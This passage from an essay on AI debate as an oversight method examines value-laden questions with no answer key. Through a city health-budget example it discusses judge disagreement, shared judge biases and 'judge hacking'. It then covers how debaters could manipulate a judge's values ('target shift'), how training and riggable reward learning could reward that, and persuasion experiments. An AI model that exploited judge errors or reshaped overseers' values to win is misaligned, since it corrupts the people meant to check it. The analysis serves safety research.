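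Much of this dispute is about whole moral outlooks, but debate only requires judges to agree on verdicts. Sam would give up five lives for the relief programme only if it helped more than 150,000 people. If it could reach only 100,000, he would fund the treatments, as Ruth would, despite their different principles. So even if we expect judges' moral outlooks to diverge, they may still agree on many value-laden questions. The divergence is most likely to matter when the options are close, and someone choosing a judge may not know in advance which questions will have close options.

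### What simulations and deliberative polls add

Andreas Freivogel's *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023) tests convergence with a formal model of reflective equilibrium like the one Beisbart and colleagues used for a single person. He simulated reflection from different starting points and measured whether the positions moved closer together. Reflection increased agreement but didn't lead everyone to the same position, even though the model may make agreement easier than it is in life. Its simulated people consider a short, fixed list of sentences and judge their positions by the same kind of score. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several positions without justifying every position.

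Deliberative polls provide evidence from real people. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, give the participants balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to hold moderated discussions and question experts. The participants then answer the survey again.

Some of these polls moved participants much closer to agreement. In deliberative polls held by eight Texas electric utilities between 1996 and 1998, the share of participants willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and colleagues report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that the two parties' supporters moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. Republican support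 fell from 79% to 40% for a proposal to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live and work legally in the United States.

Changes this large in a few days suggest that much of the original disagreement didn't come from fixed values. But agreement doesn't always increase. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean, 2013) compared participants' rankings of policy options before and after several deliberative polls. Participants moved towards a shared view of how the options were related, so more of their rankings fitted a single scale, but they did not generally agree more about which option was best. Ruth and Sam might likewise come to agree that the health budget is a choice about how to weigh a few large benefits against many small ones, and still weigh them differently.

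The people someone deliberates with also seem to affect their views. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 people in Colorado discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, became more liberal, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, became more conservative. Members of each group came to agree more with each other, while the two cities moved further apart. These results don't contradict those from deliberative polls, which differ in several ways, including their mixed groups, trained moderators and balanced briefings.

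None of this measures an idealised verdict, since a weekend is very short and people in a group sometimes agree just to get along. The polls give good reason to expect that better information would remove some disagreement, but much weaker reason to expect that reflection would remove all of it.

### Choosing the judge as choosing the target

If judges would reach different verdicts, whoever chooses the judge also chooses the target. This is fine when Askell's buyer wants a bicycle, because the buyer's own values should decide. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, similarly see nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with one person's preferences if it can significantly affect only that person, but they think a system that can shape the future of humanity should not depend on anyone's whims. For cases between these extremes, they suggest combining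 the preferences of the people with a stake in the decision. The health budget is one of these cases, since an official decides on behalf of patients, allergy sufferers and taxpayers.

The city could appoint a panel instead of one official. The usual argument for panels is Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that voters choose independently between a right answer and a wrong one, each with the same probability p of being right. As the panel grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if p > 1/2 and 0 if p < 1/2.

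Take seven judges who are each right 60% of the time. The probability that at least four are right is

C(7,4) × 0.6⁴ × 0.4³ + C(7,5) × 0.6⁵ × 0.4² + C(7,6) × 0.6⁶ × 0.4 + 0.6⁷ ≈ 0.71,

where C(7,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the seven judges. The panel is right about 71% of the time, so on the survival question, which has a correct answer, it is a real improvement on a single judge.

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, and that 60% of the city's residents would favour the treatments after ideal reflection while 40% would favour the relief. A random panel of seven will choose the treatments about 71% of the time, by the same calculation. In the other 29% of cases, the panel chooses the relief because it happens to include at least four people who would favour it. Each of them has voted correctly by their own endorsement target, so the 71% doesn't measure accuracy.

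A panel of 101 would choose the treatments about 98% of the time, so its verdict is a better estimate of what most residents would want. This doesn't mean the people in the 40% are mistaken. To treat the majority's verdict as correct for everyone, the city needs a further principle, such as that majorities should decide how to spend public money. That may be a good principle, but it doesn't follow from Condorcet's theorem.

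The verdict then depends heavily on which group the city draws the panel from. If 80% of hospital staff would favour the treatments, a panel of seven hospital staff will choose them about 97% of the time. If only 40% of allergy-clinic staff would, a panel of seven clinic staff will choose them about 29% of the time. Both panels could be careful and well informed, and checking their reasoning would not reveal that the choice of group had largely decided the outcome.

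Training can hide the disagreement. Suppose a developer draws judges from a pool in which 60% favour the treatments after hearing both sides. A debater that has no information about which judge it will face wins most often by always arguing for the treatments. Users who see only the trained system's opening answer would then get the same answer every time, with no sign of the 60–40 split among the judges. Telling the debaters which judge they face would preserve the difference between Ruth and Sam, but the developer would still have to decide whose answer the city should use.

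One remedy is to ask a question on which the judges can agree. Alice could answer that the city should fund the treatments if no number of minor benefits can outweigh a death, but should fund the relief if a season of it for 30,000 people is worth as much as a life. Ruth and Sam could both accept this conditional answer and see where they differ. The system could then return the choice to people for more deliberation, one of the fallbacks Irving and Askell suggest for such disagreements.

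### Agreeing on a procedure or a compromise

People who disagree about what to do may still agree on how to decide. One survey, run before the release of ChatGPT, asked 1,000 people in the United States which instructions they would want a powerful personal assistant, government adviser or robot to follow. The options included following the company's wishes, following the users' values, doing what the users would do with a very long time to think, and taking the action with the best outcome for society after considering many possibilities.

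Following the company's wishes did badly in every case, while following the users' values did well except when the question was about government policy. Options that involved reflection generally did better than those that didn't, and considering the outcome for society did well throughout. The government adviser is the closest case to the health budget, so the lower support for following the users' values there suggests that people may not want one official's values to decide the budget.

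This is evidence that people accept reflection as a way to decide, but not that they would accept the result. The researchers mention that religious people from different denominations might all be happy for God to settle their moral disputes, because each expects God to agree with them. Ruth and Sam could likewise support ideal reflection because each expects it to favor their own view.

They could also compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in this than in full convergence, because people who care about different things can often make trades that both prefer. Ruth might accept the allergy relief this year if Sam agrees to fund a new ambulance station, which she values more. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that bargaining can go badly if some parties gain by making threats. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach, modelled on delegates for different moral views negotiating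 a decision.

A debate could help find compromises that neither official had considered. But the best compromise needn't be anyone's ideal verdict. It also depends on each side's bargaining power, and the judges may disagree about that too.

### Errors that every judge shares

Agreement among judges is reassuring only if they would not all make the same mistake. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters are independent, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors and systematic biases can erode or reverse the advantage of a majority vote.

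Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest because of a bias they all share. Their errors are otherwise independent. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but using a panel helps much less than it would if the judges were equally accurate and their errors were fully independent.

| Panel size | Probability of a correct majority with independent errors | With the shared bias |
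|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 7 | 71% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

With the shared bias, a panel of any size is right at most 75% of the time. On the questions affected by the bias, adding judges makes the verdict less accurate. A single judge is right 30% of the time, a panel of seven about 13%, and a panel of 101 almost never. Panels of AI judges can have this problem too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single model outperformed a panel whose errors were highly correlated.

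Debate adds a further danger because debaters have a reason to find and exploit a judge's errors. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call for solutions to this "judge hacking" in a 2026 paper. As *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports, they show that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argue that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. They leave open how to weight jurors' confidence, how diverse juries should be, whether jurors should discuss the case, and how to combine human and AI jurors.

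Diversity could make a jury harder to fool. Suppose each of seven jurors wrongly accepts 5% of false claims. If they all accept the same ones, a dishonest debater can fool the whole jury with one false claim in 20. If their errors are independent, a majority accepts only about one false claim in 5,000. A strong debater might still find one of those claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial to know how a jury performs against the worst claims a debater could reach, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

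For value-laden questions, diversity has a drawback. The city wants jurors who make different mistakes, but people whose backgrounds lead them to different mistakes may also start with different values. Adding an allergy sufferer to a panel of surgeons could expose an error about how bad allergies are, but it could also change the share of the panel that would favour the relief after ideal reflection. The city can't tell which has happened from the votes alone. A partial solution is to have a diverse group look for errors and leave the final verdict to the person or people whose values are supposed to decide.

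*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists moral blind spots among the systematic errors that people could introduce into AI training. It suggests studying whether pooling judgements, weighting them by confidence and letting people discuss them would help. The agenda assumes that an AI system's outputs have a true quality that people could know in principle. Under the endorsement target, a moral blind spot is an error only if the judge's own reflection would reveal it.

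### Values that everyone inherited

Evolution could have given all judges the same moral blind spot. Dale and Saad illustrate this worry with a pill that makes you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Learning that you took the pill doesn't show the belief is false, but it removes your reason for holding it. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments claim natural selection shaped human values in a similar way, whether or not they were true.

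Suppose natural selection gave everyone a strong urge to rescue people in immediate danger, and this urge makes all seven panel members favour the treatments. Their agreement is then no evidence that the treatments are better. Adding more people to the panel won't help, because they will have the same urge.

Dale and Saad argue that the endorsement target doesn't entirely avoid this problem, even though it doesn't require the judges' values to match anything independent of them. People may want their values to take the best evidence into account, including evidence about where those values came from. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong but would give up this belief after fully informed reflection on its evolutionary origins. By that person's own standards, the belief is mistaken. Ruth and Sam could react differently to the same evolutionary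 facts, so the arguments could create new disagreement as well as reveal shared error.

Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial", and they consider arguments against all moral values less plausible than arguments against particular ones. If the most ambitious version were right and human values were mistaken beyond repair, nobody could make even a reasonable guess about the right values. This would be as serious a problem for any other method of AI oversight as for debate. The narrower arguments matter more in practice, because debaters could raise them and judges could decide whether to revise the value being challenged.

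### Allowing for errors nobody can locate

In 2025, Irving proposed a way to deal with systematic errors that doesn't rely on judges disagreeing with one another. He assumes that human answers are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to defeat Alice's argument, may pick any set of questions up to that fraction and change the human answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives every such change, so the method protects against these errors even if every human would make them.

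The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on how the questions are chosen. If people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters might still steer most debates into that 1%. A limit based on ordinary questions could therefore be a poor guide to how often people are wrong about the questions the debaters ask.

The protection may also be too strong for value-laden questions. A reader pointed out that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few answers that matter to the question under debate. Judgements about whether allergy relief can outweigh a death are a tiny share of everything people might ask, so Bob could replace all of them. Alice would then have no winning argument for either budget option, so the city would avoid a wrong answer but get no help.

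Someone also has to choose ε. One objection in the same discussion was that nobody can measure how often people are wrong about questions with no known answers. Irving replied that, for some questions, a larger or more expert team with more time can produce better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. For the endorsement target, a developer could compare Ruth's quick answers with her answers after a month. This would reveal some errors, but not the ones she still makes after a month.

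Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written extensively on decision theory, raised a broader worry in a discussion with Irving about the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 sketch of a safety case for debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Dai thinks people tend to accept mistaken philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. He points to the split between analytic and continental philosophy, and to analytic philosophers who remain confident in opposing positions. Philosophy also moves slowly, so a mistake may go unnoticed for a long time. He said several formal theories that at first looked promising, including some in decision theory, turned out to have serious flaws.

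Irving was more optimistic. He compared these theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works well within limits that people have tested. Physicists saw signs of those limits long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. Similarly, a debater might convince a judge that no theory people can trust can answer a question, even if the judge couldn't follow a better theory. The system would then decline to answer. Irving acknowledged that this limits what people can get from AI and would be dangerous if success depended on having the better theory, such as in a contest between AI systems.

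Dai replied that people can see their theories fail on some questions but can't define exactly where they work. An AI system built to use Newtonian physics for every physical question could be disastrous, especially if it had opponents who knew better. For the health budget, Irving's approach requires the official to recognise when ordinary moral intuition is no longer reliable. That seems possible in very strange situations, but it is much harder for a familiar choice about medicine, where a mistake shared by everyone would feel like common sense.

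Another participant in the discussion distinguished questions whose answers take a lot of work to find from questions with no independent answer, where people have to deliberate about what they want. They put ethics in the second group and saw choosing how to deliberate as separate from making debate work. This separation is reasonable for the survival question but harder to maintain under the endorsement target, because how the judge deliberates helps define the answer that debate is supposed to find.

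Dai hopes that humanity can make philosophical progress if people are left to work things out for themselves. But he thinks this process probably couldn't withstand much outside pressure to reach particular conclusions. Two AI systems trained to persuade a judge would apply that kind of pressure.

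## How persuasion can move the target

Two skilled debaters could push the official into a verdict that the official would take back after ideal reflection. They could also change the official so much that ideal reflection would now lead to a different answer. The official may then never want to take the verdict back, and the city could mistake the official's confidence for success.

### Verdict error and target shift

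Call the official J₀ before the debate and J₁ after it. V(J₁) is the verdict the official gives at the end, and T(J) is the verdict that a judge J would reach after ideal reflection. The reference judge, whose reflection defines the target, is J₀. A debate can then fail in two ways:

- Verdict error: V(J₁) ≠ T(J₀), although T(J₁) = T(J₀).
- Target shift: T(J₁) ≠ T(J₀).

Suppose that before the debate, ideal reflection would have led the official to fund the treatments. There are four possible outcomes.

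| | The official funds the treatments | The official funds the relief |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection after the debate would still lead to the treatments | Success | Verdict error |
| Reflection after the debate would now lead to the relief | Target shift, but the verdict still matches the old target | Target shift, and the verdict matches the new target |

If Bob says the city has 400,000 allergy sufferers when it has 200,000, and the official chooses the relief as a result, that is a verdict error. The official would change their mind if they saw the register.

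Suppose all of Bob's figures are right, but he spends the debate persuading the official that sympathy for individual patients is a weakness in a public servant. By the end, the official is ashamed of that sympathy and has begun to lose it. Reflection that starts from J₁ starts without the sympathy, and may end with the relief. The damage can stay hidden at first. The official might still fund the treatments this year because the case for them was so strong, then apply the new standard to next year's budget.

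New facts can't cause a target shift, because ideal reflection already includes all the relevant facts. Learning them only brings the official's verdict closer to T(J₀). The same is true of any argument the official would have considered anyway, unless the order of arguments matters, as it did with P and Q. So target shift is possible only if the result of ideal reflection depends on where the person starts. If every starting point led to the same verdict, every failure of debate would be a verdict error.

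One could also define ideal reflection so that it undoes the effects of manipulation. J₁ would then get their sympathy back before starting to reflect, and the target wouldn't move. But applying this definition requires a way to tell manipulation from learning.

Asking the official afterwards doesn't reveal a target shift, because the answers come from J₁. The city could ask whether they are happy with the verdict, whether they still agree with it after a month's thought, and whether Bob treated them unfairly. The month might help the official notice a verdict error. After a target shift, though, the official would say that they are happy, that the month has made them more certain, and that Bob helped them overcome their sentimentality.

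Surveying the official before the debate would be of limited help in detecting a target shift. If the official favoured the treatments before the debate and the relief after it, the city would learn only that their answer had changed. The first answer may have been careless, and Bob may have led the official to what J₀ would have concluded with more thought. To detect a target shift, the city would have to compare T(J₀) with T(J₁), and it can't observe either.

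### How training can reward target shift

Training pays a debater for verdicts. Bob gets the same reward for changing the official's standards as for meeting them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem with a reward function that depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state. The usual mathematical model of a learning system instead uses a single fixed reward function to score everything the system does.

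In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user who doesn't want to see them. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up the scores as he gives them, the total returns to zero after the second exposure and rises with each one after that. Over any period longer than two steps, the system's best policy is to convert him.

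The same arithmetic applies if one official judges many debates. Suppose Bob has a 50% chance of winning each debate by ordinary argument. He could instead use the first debate to weaken the official's sympathy for patients. This would cut his chance of winning that debate to 20% but raise his chance of winning each later one to 70%. Over n debates, he can expect 0.5n wins from ordinary argument, or 0.2 + 0.7(n − 1) from changing the official. Over three debates, he can expect 1.5 wins from ordinary argument and 1.6 from changing the official, and the gap grows with each additional debate.

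A developer could reward each debate separately, so that Bob gains nothing from planning ahead. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter planning period removes some incentives to influence people but not all, because some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. They liken standard training from human feedback to scoring a system by the person's final state, because people rate an output after it has affected them. The official also gives the verdict after hearing the debate, so Bob can benefit from changing the official's standards within a single debate.

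One model usually plays both sides, which may also offer some protection. A shift towards the relief helps the copy that argues for it and hurts the other, so the model gains nothing overall. This gives the model less incentive to plan a shift in a particular direction, but standards can drift without a plan. If statements that belittle sympathy win slightly more often, training will make them more common. The official will hear them in more debates and may come to find them natural, and then they will win even more often. If the developer trains another model to predict the official's verdicts, it will learn the new standard too.

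Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study systems that learn their goal while pursuing it. They call the learning process riggable if the system's choices can change, on average, which goal it learns, and uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the system can't affect.

The running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. If the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. In one simulation, both parents would have said doctor, and the system learned not to ask either. Without an answer, it treated the two goals as equally likely, so it could go straight for the banker's reward and count half of it. It scored 4.9 by its own count, but −0.1 by the goal either parent would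 have given it.

Bob could similarly steer the official away from asking whether any amount of allergy relief can outweigh a death, if he expects the answer to hurt his case. Debate has an advantage here because Alice can raise the question herself.

Armstrong and colleagues also show that a process can leave the average goal unchanged and still allow manipulation. In their example, a coin decides which side a system plays in a chess game, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the coin lands, the system can swap the goals so that its goal becomes for its own side to lose, which is much easier. The goal is still a win for White half the time and a win for Black the other half, but the system now does the opposite of what its designers intended. The equivalent for debate would be debates that moved some officials' targets from the treatments to the relief and just as many the other way,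 which a developer who checked only for average drift would not detect.

### What experiments on persuasion show

These models show that a system could gain from moving people's standards. How far AI systems can move those standards is an empirical question, and most of the evidence is about political opinions.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect on agreement remained.

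They also tested a form of training close to what debate would involve. A reward model learned to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief, and at each turn the system generated at least 12 replies and chose the one with the highest predicted effect. For open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points on average. One small model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Training and prompting that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

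*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people. The persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn cash bonuses. They moved people's agreement with UK policy positions by 8.3 points on average. AI systems beat them by 4.6 points in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

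Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero.

Both studies measured opinions about policy. Someone may come to support a policy because they now care about different things or because they have a new belief about what the policy would do, and a rating of their position doesn't separate the two. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) tracks a person's preferences and their beliefs about the world as separate variables.

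Much of the persuasion seems to have come from changing people's beliefs. In the 2025 study, the most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. Recasting the issue in moral terms worked worse than a bare instruction to be persuasive. In the 2026 study, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This threatens the accuracy of verdicts, but it looks more like verdict error than target shift.

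The 2026 study also let people give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who had talked to an AI system gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. But about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. People may have been in a generous mood the first time, or have learned something about the charity that they later forgot.

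Research on moral judgements comes closer to testing whether persuasion changes values. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people an argument from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one life to save five, then asked them to judge a trolley case. The advice influenced their judgements, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most of them said they would have given the same answer without it, so a judge's own report that they have not been swayed is weak evidence. But a changed answer to one case doesn't show a lasting change in what someone cares about.

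The best evidence of lasting change comes from studies of human persuaders, not AI. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, found that ten-minute doorstep conversations, in which canvassers encouraged voters to take another person's perspective, reduced prejudice for at least three months. This is plausibly a change in values, but it needn't be a target shift, because many of those voters might have given up the prejudice anyway after enough thought. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, AI models that used a version of this technique were less persuasive than models given the basic instruction, though these experiments again measured political opinion.

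There is good evidence that AI systems can change opinions, some evidence that they can change moral judgements in the short term, and no direct evidence that they have shifted anyone's target. In the two large studies, participants talked to one persuader with no opponent, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. But a single 14-minute conversation is a much weaker influence than years of judging debates.

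### Telling moral learning from manipulation

Not every target shift is bad. An official who becomes more compassionate after years of hearing from patients may then have a different ideal verdict, and many people would call that moral growth. The city needs a way to distinguish this kind of change from what Bob did.

It could let the earlier self decide, and accept a change only if J₀ would approve of it. But a change in values nearly always looks like a loss when judged by the old values. If J₀ thinks the treatments matter more, J₀ has a reason to object to becoming someone who would fund the relief, however good the process. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that serves only the preferences a user had at the start. If the user began by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

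Scoring a system by a person's earlier preferences doesn't guarantee that it will leave those preferences unchanged. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet, and he will then wish it hadn't.

The later self's approval is far too easy to get, as the grateful readers of the surgeon's memoir showed. In another case from Carroll and colleagues, a woman asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied, so it does that instead. She ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

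Requiring approval from both selves is safer. Carroll and colleagues call a system's behaviour unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that could result rates it at least as highly as inaction. They find that in many cases only inaction passes this test. A debate that turns a supporter of the treatments into a supporter of the relief would probably fail it, because J₀ would rather the city had held no debate. The rule would therefore forbid most changes of mind about values, including good ones.

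A compromise is to weigh the selves against each other. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that someone whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. This is sensible for decisions about one's own life, such as whether to have children, but less suitable when someone else can create the future self. Suppose J₀ prefers the treatments by 10 points, and Bob can produce a J₁ who prefers the relief by 30. With equal weights, the relief is chosen. J₀ needs more than three-quarters of the weight to prevent this, and Bob can always try to produce a J₁ who prefers the relief even more strongly. One could give no weight to selves that result from manipulation, but that again requires a test for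 manipulation.

The test can't rely on the scores alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in the conspiracy example can seem desirable if you keep all the numbers and change the story. The same numbers might fit a child who hates piano lessons at first but comes to love music through them. The two cases differ in how the change came about.

That suggests rules about the means of influence. Kanwal and Tran propose several, including limits on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences compared with a baseline, such as how the person would have developed with minimal intervention or with a human tutor. Suppose the official thinks saving one life is worth relieving 50,000 people for a season. Saving five lives is then worth relieving 250,000 people, more than the 200,000 the city can relieve, so the official funds the treatments. If each debate may lower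 the 50,000 by up to 5%, it could fall below 40,000 after five debates, which would change the verdict. A limit on the total change, say 15%, would prevent this. But it would also prevent the official from lowering the figure further for good reasons, such as coming to understand how miserable a bad allergy can be.

Kanwal and Tran also require that a system not increase a person's factual errors. This would rule out Bob's false figure of 400,000 but not his attack on sympathy, because they don't apply the requirement to moral disagreement. It would also allow accurate statements that he had selected to steer the official, which is the problem *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* raises.

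A more promising approach is to ask J₀ about means without mentioning outcomes. Before the debate, the official could say they are willing to be changed by patients' accounts, counterexamples and evidence of their own biases, but not by flattery, shaming or stories a debater picked for their emotional force without saying so. This gives the earlier self authority over the process and still allows a surprising result. It assumes that the official can foresee the important techniques and has consistent views about them. An official who wants to be less sentimental might have listed shaming as acceptable.

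### What the remedies assume

The most direct remedy is to fix the reference judge in advance. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a system that must pursue the goal someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't affect that goal, but a system that must pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own instructions. They suggest a third version, in which the system must pursue the goal the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still change what is in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so.

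The city could ask the official to record, before the debate, how they weigh deaths against minor relief. Someone else could then apply those weights to the facts that the debaters establish. Bob would gain nothing from changing the official, since J₁ wouldn't decide the outcome. This assumes that the record covers whatever comes up and that nobody has already manipulated J₀. If earlier debates had manipulated J₀, the record would preserve the manipulated weights.

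It would also block real moral improvement. The city can record only what J₀ thinks now, not T(J₀), which in theory already contains every improvement that the official would reach by their own reflection. If the official wrote down 30,000 seasons of relief per life as a careless guess, the record would lead to the relief, even if a good debate would have shown them their mistake. Even a perfect record of T(J₀) would leave out any improvement that the official could reach only by first becoming a different sort of person.

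A reference judge could instead follow the changes that would have happened without the AI system, as in the last version of the envelope. Carroll and colleagues note that this avoids completely freezing people's values but gives up on AI helping anyone improve faster than they would have without it. Someone must also estimate what the official would have come to think without AI, which will be hard if AI systems have already influenced the official's colleagues, newspapers and friends.

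Updating the reference from time to time is another option. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, an AI assistant's picture of its user's values, M, follows the user's actual values, V, by the rule

M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the picture catches up. The assistant in turn pulls the user towards M. Tomašev and colleagues find in their analysis and simulations that a constant strong pull can hold people to outdated values when social conditions change, and that a more adaptive approach may be better. These are simulations, not data about people. They also assume that each social environment has a best set of values, which gives the model a standard for calling someone's values outdated. The endorsement target has no such standard outside the judge.

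The same rule applies to a slowly moving reference in debate. Suppose the reference judge's support for the treatments is 0.7, debates have pushed the official's own support down to 0.3, and λ is 0.1. The reference falls below 0.5 after seven updates. The slow reference delays the shift but doesn't prevent it, and it would delay a real improvement by just as long. Armstrong and colleagues think this trade-off is hard to escape, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

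Debate can counter manipulation because the opponent can point it out. When Bob tells the official that sympathy is weakness, Alice can say that he is shaming the official because he has no answer to her argument. Suppose manipulation raises Bob's chance of winning from 50% to 70% if Alice doesn't expose it, and he always loses if she does. Manipulation then lowers his overall chance of winning if she exposes it more than two times in seven.

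This requires Alice to recognise the manipulation, the official to believe her, and Bob to lose the debate because he was exposed. The official may not be able to tell a sound accusation from a false one. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Those people had no opposing debater to help them, so the official might do better. But Alice also wants to win, and she will use manipulation herself if that works better than exposing Bob's. She has no reason to object to a shift that helps her, or to one that will matter only in someone else's debate.

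Limiting the length of statements should help against persuasion by sheer volume. In the 2026 experiments, AI systems normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than elite debaters who had practised against AI. However, those debaters still moved people by 9.7 points, so the limits removed the AI system's advantage but left a substantial effect. Some ways of changing a person's values also need very few words. Length limits cut honest explanation too, and they favour the side with a few large considerations.

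Much of the effect of a conversation fades, so the city could also wait some months between the debate and the verdict. This would protect against a passing mood but not against a target shift that the official's own reflection reinforces, and by then the official may have forgotten the good arguments too.

Finally, the developer could use a fresh judge for each debate, so that no one's standards drift over hundreds of debates. This assumes that the harm builds up slowly, but a debater could still change a judge's standards within one debate, and training would still reward whatever does so most reliably across the pool. New judges may also arrive with standards that AI systems have already influenced elsewhere. For factual points, such as the number of allergy sufferers, fresh judges are a precaution with little downside. But on the question of how much a death matters, a new official may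 reflectively endorse a different answer, which would change the target.

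## What experiments can show without an answer key

The city can learn how often debate causes each of these failures only from experiments. But in nearly all debate experiments so far, researchers have scored the judge's verdict against an answer key, and there is no answer key for the health budget.

The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common design. The judge answers a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without reading it. The debaters have read it and can show the judge verified quotations. Guessing would be right half the time in both debate and consultancy, so the experimenters can see how much each improves the judge's accuracy over guessing.

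*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises the early results. In 2022, short debates didn't make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters could help weaker judges in the same setting. Kenton and colleagues found that year that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain from training the debaters, which earlier work had failed to achieve.

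### From facts to values

These results are relevant to both targets if an idealised judge would give the answer in the key. That is a safe assumption for a question about a story, since anyone with unlimited time could read the story. Applying the results to the budget question requires several more assumptions.

Debate can lead the official to their ideal verdict only if that verdict is settled. Suppose debate leads judges to the right answer on 70% of factual questions, and does equally well on value-laden questions that have a settled verdict. If 20% of value-laden questions have no settled verdict, debate will lead judges to the ideal verdict on 70% of the remaining 80%, or 56% of all value-laden questions.

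The debaters must also know something about the ideal verdict that the official doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. A critic could agree or disagree with a proposed answer, and the judge then decided whether the answer was correct. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

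On the budget, a critic would have to be better than the official at recognising what the official would conclude after ideal reflection. That is plausible where the verdict depends on medical facts, but less plausible where it depends on what the official cares about. Developers can measure a critic's advantage on programming problems before relying on it, but on the budget they would have to guess. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that their result extends to areas where no program can check the answer.

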